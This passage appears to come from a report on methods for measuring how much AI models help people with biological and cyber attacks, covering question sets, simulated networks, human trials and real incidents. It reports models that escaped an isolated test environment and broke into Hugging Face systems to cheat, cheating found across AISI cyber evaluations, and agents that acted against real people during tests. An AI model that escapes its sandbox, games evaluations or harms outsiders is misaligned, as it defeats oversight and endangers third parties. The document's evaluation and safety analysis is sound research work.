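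Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task. The non-experts were there to imitate attackers who don't know the technical terms, a group that most question sets leave out. The researchers kept 1,361 of the 2,991 questions after removing those that were unclear, repeated, about terrorism in general or easy to answer without AI. They planned to turn these into the exact prompts for testing models later.

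The structure lets evaluators trace a model's score back to particular tasks. A plain average would lose that advantage, because the largest category, with 279 questions, would count more than nine times as much as the smallest, with 30. Removing the easy questions is also debatable. It makes sense if the test is meant to measure what a model knows that people can't find with a search engine. But Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that a model also gives uplift if it gathers public information much faster than a person could, and a test without easy questions may miss that.

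*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI systems that act as biology researchers, criticises the framework for focusing on tasks without explaining how risk escalates from one stage of misuse to the next. Ackerman and colleagues admit the more basic difficulty that the people who design such tests have never carried out a biological attack. These designers have to rely on past cases and reasoning, and could miss a step or route that a determined attacker would find.

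*ABC-Bench* (2026), one of the sets that Zhang and colleagues used, follows a similar principle, that tasks should match the steps of a path to harm so that the results together can help estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. As with written plans, though, an average score can hide failure at a step the path requires. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models helped novices a great deal on two of the three tasks, but everyone scored zero on the third, with or without a model.

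A better method is to score each possible route by its weakest essential task and then look at the highest-scoring route, since attackers can choose their route. The task labels from Ackerman and colleagues' experts contain most of the information needed for this.

Such a score would still measure answers, and the laboratory trial shows that people can have a model's answers and fail anyway. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends first running one or more large laboratory experiments to find out exactly where models help people, then writing test questions about those points. For Hong and colleagues' trial, this would mean asking new models to design the clones that earlier models got wrong. A model that still failed would be unlikely to help novices much with that task. If a model succeeded, that would be a good reason to run the laboratory trial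 again.

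## Cyber exercises and real intrusions

A cyber exercise can use the same software and tools as a real break-in, so a proxy can resemble its target much more closely here than in biology. Investigators also sometimes discover real intrusions, which researchers can compare with the exercises. But many of the most striking results come from AI systems working alone, and researchers can't calculate an uplift ratio from those.

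### Puzzles and simulated networks

To solve a capture-the-flag puzzle, a player must find a hidden piece of text called the flag. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) notes that this gives a clear test of success and that researchers can run the puzzles in a controlled setting. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the player must carry out many connected steps. The usual argument for using either as a proxy is step coverage, meaning that the exercise includes steps that a real intrusion requires.

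| | Typical exercise | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The designers planted at least one | There may be none that the attacker can find |
| Defenders | Often absent | May notice and respond |
| Detection | Costs nothing | Can end the attack or lead to arrest |
| Size | From one machine to a few dozen | Often thousands, most of them irrelevant |
| Starting point | Often inside the network | Usually outside it |
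| Employees | None | Attackers can trick them, but they can also raise the alarm |
| Choice of target | None | The attacker can look for a weak one |

Most of these differences make the exercise easier than a real attack, but it can also be harder because there are no employees to trick and no other targets to try. An attacker who could break into only 1% of companies might try 500 and get into about five, but would probably fail an exercise with a single well-built network.

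### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and involves about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

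In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Full completions | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
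| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

Ten attempts per model are too few for fine comparisons. Chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview (p ≈ 0.37).

Completion rates also depend heavily on how reliable a model is at each step. If the steps were independent and any failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would complete the range 27% of the time, and one at 98% would complete it 52% of the time. A modest improvement in a model can therefore look like a sudden jump in danger.

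A second range, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't complete it because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure was almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. The range had no active defenders, and actions that would have triggered alerts carried no penalty. Suppose a model completes 60% of its attempts on an undefended range. If each of the 32 steps had a 3% chance of triggering an alert that ended the attack, the completion rate would fall to about 23%. If the chance were 10%, it would fall to about 2%. A model might avoid some alerts by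 working more cautiously, but a range without alerts gives it no reason to do so.

A completed exercise may not reflect the skill it was designed to test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Researchers therefore need to check how a model obtained a flag before counting the exercise as a success.

### A range with no planted way in

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route that its designers planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber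 range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168.

These results largely answer the objection that models succeed only where someone has left them a solution. However, a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Real companies make such mistakes too, but the runs don't show how often the models would have succeeded without this one. AISI plans to test starting points both inside and outside the network in the next version.

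Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably solve this range, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform on other networks, because every attempt was at the same task. Zero Energy also had automated protection but no security staff, real users or cloud services, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result is more worrying for companies with weak security, which attackers can seek out, than for those with capable security teams.

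### What a model's score implies about uplift

None of these range results measures uplift, because no people attempted the ranges with and without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same tasks. Without the AI-alone results, researchers can't tell whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's work.

A model's own score is still informative about uplift when a person can hand over the whole task. Suppose 2% of novices can complete a range unaided, and an AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself, completes it 60% of the time. Novices who start the agent and leave it alone should also succeed about 60% of the time, so U would be 30. Novices who ask the same model for advice and type every command themselves might succeed 5% of the time, for a U of 2.5. Experts who already succeed 60% of the time would save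 effort by handing over the task, but their U would be 1.

### Trials with people

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models included one of the first cyber uplift studies. Sixty-two volunteers attempted one hacking exercise with only the internet, then a different one with both the internet and the model, and Meta found no significant uplift. Since everyone used the model second, practice or differences in difficulty could have distorted the comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues count Meta's work among studies with small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

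*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 157 novices and more technical participants to work on three simulated attacks with or without AI. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

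Uplift in completing a whole attack was generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks provide little evidence about uplift. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. These differences can't be converted into uplift ratios without the success rates in each group.

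AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, multiplying the early gains across the later steps would badly overstate the effect on the whole attack. The pattern also suggests that an exercise that begins with detailed instructions could miss much of the benefit.

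Among participants who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. These comparisons leave out people who didn't finish, so they are no longer randomized. If AI helps slower people finish just before the deadline, their times raise the AI group's average and make the speedup look smaller.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three more attempts. Working safeguards may therefore have lowered the measured uplift, as in RAND's study of written plans.

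In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found a clearer effect on partial progress. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices got 0.88 steps further on average with AI-written code than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers instead combined the effects from each task, they estimated a 59% chance that someone with the code would get further than someone without it. The interval (46% to 72%) included 50%, which would mean no effect.

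Weaker participants seemed to gain the most, closing an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. Part of this could be regression to the mean, because people who happen to do badly once usually do better the next time. Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring skill with a separate test beforehand.

A large hacking contest suggested the opposite about who benefits. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight and 958 that did not. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as unassisted teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI.

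This may be because novices benefit from explanations while experts are better at directing and correcting agents. But the contest did not randomly assign teams to use AI, and those that entered with agents may already have been better or more motivated. The contest is therefore weak evidence about uplift, even though it had far more participants than the trials.

### The same challenges with newer AI

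After the RAND trial, some of its researchers tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only to deal with programs that had frozen.

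The people in the trial had eight hours, and almost none completed the harder attacks even with AI. So an inability argument based on that trial would have become outdated within months. The comparison can't show whether the newer models or the switch from chatbots to an agent made the difference, because both changed at once. Running one of the 2025 models as an agent would help separate the two effects.

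Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but researchers operated the agent, and novices might choose the wrong settings or give up when a program freezes. A trial could test the claim directly by giving novices the agent. It would need to reset the target systems between attempts, since one model saved time by building on progress that another had left behind.

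Harder puzzles would still have no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend exercises in which people try to detect and stop the attack, though they acknowledge that the results will depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders can use AI too, so the trial could vary AI access on both sides. AI might double attackers' success against defenders without it but leave success unchanged when both sides have it. A test with no defenders could not detect that difference, which would be the most useful result for policy.

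### Intrusions outside the exercise

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which human operators used its Claude model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen, describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". Even if that is accurate, the share of the work that AI did does not measure uplift. Skilled operators might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly. Or AI might have let them attack many more targets without raising their success rate against any one of them.

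In the 2026 cases, models reached real organisations' systems during tests, without a human attacker directing them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the best-known case. In July, models in an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

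This shows that models' success in cyber exercises can carry over to at least one real company, but not that an attacker could direct the same models against any company they chose. The models were also being tested inside an AI company, so their access and safeguards may have differed from those of publicly available models.

AISI had an incident of its own in August, while comparing a new range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

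The incident shows that making a cyber proxy more realistic can make it dangerous. Removing internet access makes the test safer but less like a real attack, so evaluators need to say which of an attacker's tools the agent lacked. The share of runs that went wrong is not an estimate of how often attackers would succeed, because nobody had asked the agents to attack those people.

### Why incidents don't give an uplift ratio

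An incident can prove that something is possible, but estimating uplift requires success rates with and without AI. Suppose investigators learn of 100 successful intrusions in a year, 30 by attackers using AI and 70 by attackers without it. Suppose also that the attackers without AI made 7,000 attempts, so 1% succeeded, but that the number of attempts with AI is unknown. The investigators then can't calculate the success rate with AI, so they can't estimate uplift.

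| Attempts with AI | Success rate with AI | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 6,000 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Data on real intrusions would be worse, because victims don't notice every intrusion, let alone every failed attempt, and often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. This would help because AI companies can see suspicious requests but often not what happened afterwards, while victims may see the intrusion but often not the requests that preceded it. But attackers who use AI may differ in skill from those who don't, or choose different targets, so even complete records would not isolate the effect of AI.

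Penetration tests, in which a company hires people to try to break into its own systems, could provide better evidence. They would let researchers study something very close to the target task with the company's permission. AISI plans to track how AI-assisted penetration tests perform on real systems. Researchers could measure both successful intrusions and detection by randomly assigning testers to work with or without AI and not warning the company's security staff. The testers would be professionals, so the results would not apply to novices. Many companies may also refuse to allow AI agents on live systems after the incidents of 2026. The closest substitute would then be a copy of the network, defended by the company's own staff.
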